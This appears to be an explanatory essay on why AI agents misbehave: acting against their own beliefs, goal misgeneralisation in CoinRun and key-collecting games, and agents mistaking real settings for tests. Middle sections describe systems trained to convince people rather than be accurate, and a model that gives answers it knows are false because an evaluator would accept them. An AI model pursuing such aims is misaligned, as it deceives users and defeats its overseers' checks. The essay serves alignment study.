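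Some of their other evidence doesn't rely on the fitted values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, along with its answers to six questions about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those changes did any of the six answers switch between right and wrong. In 161 cases, the preferred move went from good to bad, and all six answers were right in 66 of these. Most changes of plan, good or bad, therefore didn't seem to come from learning or forgetting one of these facts.

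The written reasoning strongly affected the move. The researchers added a sentence to it claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This nearly always changed the preferred move when the model was undecided, and changed it 62.5% of the time even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. The added sentence didn't mention walls or keys, but it may have changed the model's belief about which move was best.

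The grid is a very simple environment, so the gap may not be as large elsewhere. Older models often placed bets that contradicted their own forecasts, but the decisions of the most capable recent models follow their credences much more closely.

### Learning to go right instead of to the coin

An agent that acts consistently on accurate beliefs can still act badly if it has the wrong aim. It can learn the wrong aim when training rewards the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but didn't make the answers more accurate. An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

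Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but wasn't using them to get the coin.

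Langosco and colleagues say an agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in a new situation and behaves more like something pursuing a goal than like a program without one. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about doesn't count.

A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%).

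Another possible explanation is that the agent wants the coin but falsely believes that coins are always on the right. We can compare the two explanations by looking at what the agent does when it reaches the end and finds no coin. In one level described in *CoinRun*, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. An agent that wanted the coin and noticed it should have gone back, as another agent in the same study did. This favours the explanation that the standard agent was aiming to go right. However, it may never have learned to recognise the coin, so we can't be sure that it had accurate beliefs about where the coin was.

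In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it was worth picking up every one. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had no trouble finding keys or chests, but it had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake.

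Even an agent that knows everything about its environment sometimes can't work out which aim its developers intended. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so an agent with perfect knowledge of the maze could still have chosen either object.

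More varied training often helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner for cheese, the researchers had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the location.

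Later work has tested the explanation more carefully. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored failing agents on the unintended goal, which training had never directly rewarded, and concluded that they were still capable enough to pursue it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training. It tested more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 new environments, and noted that researchers know little about the combined effect of several stages of training.

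### Does experience correct aims as well as beliefs?

Some AI safety researchers argue that it is much easier to give an agent accurate beliefs than the aims its developers intended, because experience corrects false beliefs whatever the agent wants. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse overestimates how much weight a shelf can hold. When the shelf collapses, the agent has a reason to revise its belief, whether it wants to serve customers or to send out as many parcels as possible. But if it wants to send out parcels whatever is in them, shipping thousands of empty boxes gives it no reason to change that aim, even if it knows that its developers wanted satisfied customers.

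Another argument is that understanding its environment helps an agent with almost any difficult task, so even badly designed training tends to produce useful knowledge. But an agent can learn the intended aim only from feedback about that aim, and if the feedback contains mistakes, it will learn something else. An agent that gets better at reasoning about one subject will also often do better at others, but learning part of the intended aim may not create similar pressure to learn the rest.

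Critics reply that training feedback corrects behaviour as well as beliefs, since developers can penalise unwanted behaviour just as they penalise wrong predictions. As an agent stops making crude mistakes, feedback can correct subtler ones. For example, if an agent has learned never to lie, further feedback can teach it to make an exception when it should lie to protect someone. In CoinRun, a small number of suitable training levels changed what the agent pursued, which gives this reply some support.

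Feedback can only distinguish aims that lead to different behaviour during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in all the training situations. It shows that an agent trained in such an environment may pursue the unintended goal elsewhere. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever an evaluator marks its answer correct. It could learn to aim for true answers or for answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both aims lead to the same answers and the same reward. After training, on a question where the evaluator would be wrong, a model with the second aim would give the false answer even if it knew the truth.

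False beliefs can survive training for the same reason. The taxi model found short routes despite having a badly wrong map, because its usual trips didn't expose the errors. Critics are therefore right that training corrects mistakes in both beliefs and aims only if the training situations reveal them.

The argument for a difference between beliefs and aims is stronger after training. A situation that exposes a false belief often gives the agent the evidence to correct it. Slocum and colleagues' models, for example, gave up implanted falsehoods much more often when a search returned the truth. When a situation exposes an unintended aim, the evidence is mainly useful to people, who have to notice the behaviour and retrain the model. An agent that aims to do what its developers want is the exception, because it could correct itself on learning that it had misunderstood them, but developers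 would first have to give it that aim.

Neither side's case is complete, because a false belief may do damage before evidence from the world corrects it. In practice, the two sides mostly disagree about whether developers can create training situations in which unintended aims lead to visibly different behaviour, and whether they can judge that behaviour correctly. Both are easy when the aim is to collect a coin, but much harder when an agent carries out long tasks that people can't fully check.

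### Mistaking the real world for a test

An agent can also behave badly because it has a false belief about its setting, even if it has the intended aim and accurate beliefs about almost everything else. Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a copy of an online shop by placing thousands of fake orders, but accidentally connects the agent to the real shop. The agent believes it is using the copy, so it places the orders and disrupts the real shop.

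An agent that harms a shop because it wrongly believes the shop isn't real would look the same from the outside as an agent that doesn't care about the harm. To distinguish them, the developer could tell the agent that the shop is real and show it some evidence. If the agent stops, the false belief probably explains what it did. If it understands and keeps going, correcting the belief isn't enough, and the developer has to look at what it is aiming for or why its beliefs aren't guiding its actions.

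Beliefs about whether a setting is a test are unusually hard to get right, because developers try to make tests look real. Suppose 99 of every 100 shops an agent encounters are test copies, and it can't tell them from real ones. A credence of 0.99 that a given shop is a copy would be perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier penalty of only about 0.01. But an agent that always acted as if it were in a test would still do harm in the one real shop. If placing the orders has benefit b in a test and does harm c in a real shop, it is worthwhile only when 0.99b is greater than 0.01c. When the harm would be more than 99 times the benefit, the agent should check with someone first, even though it is almost certainly in a test.
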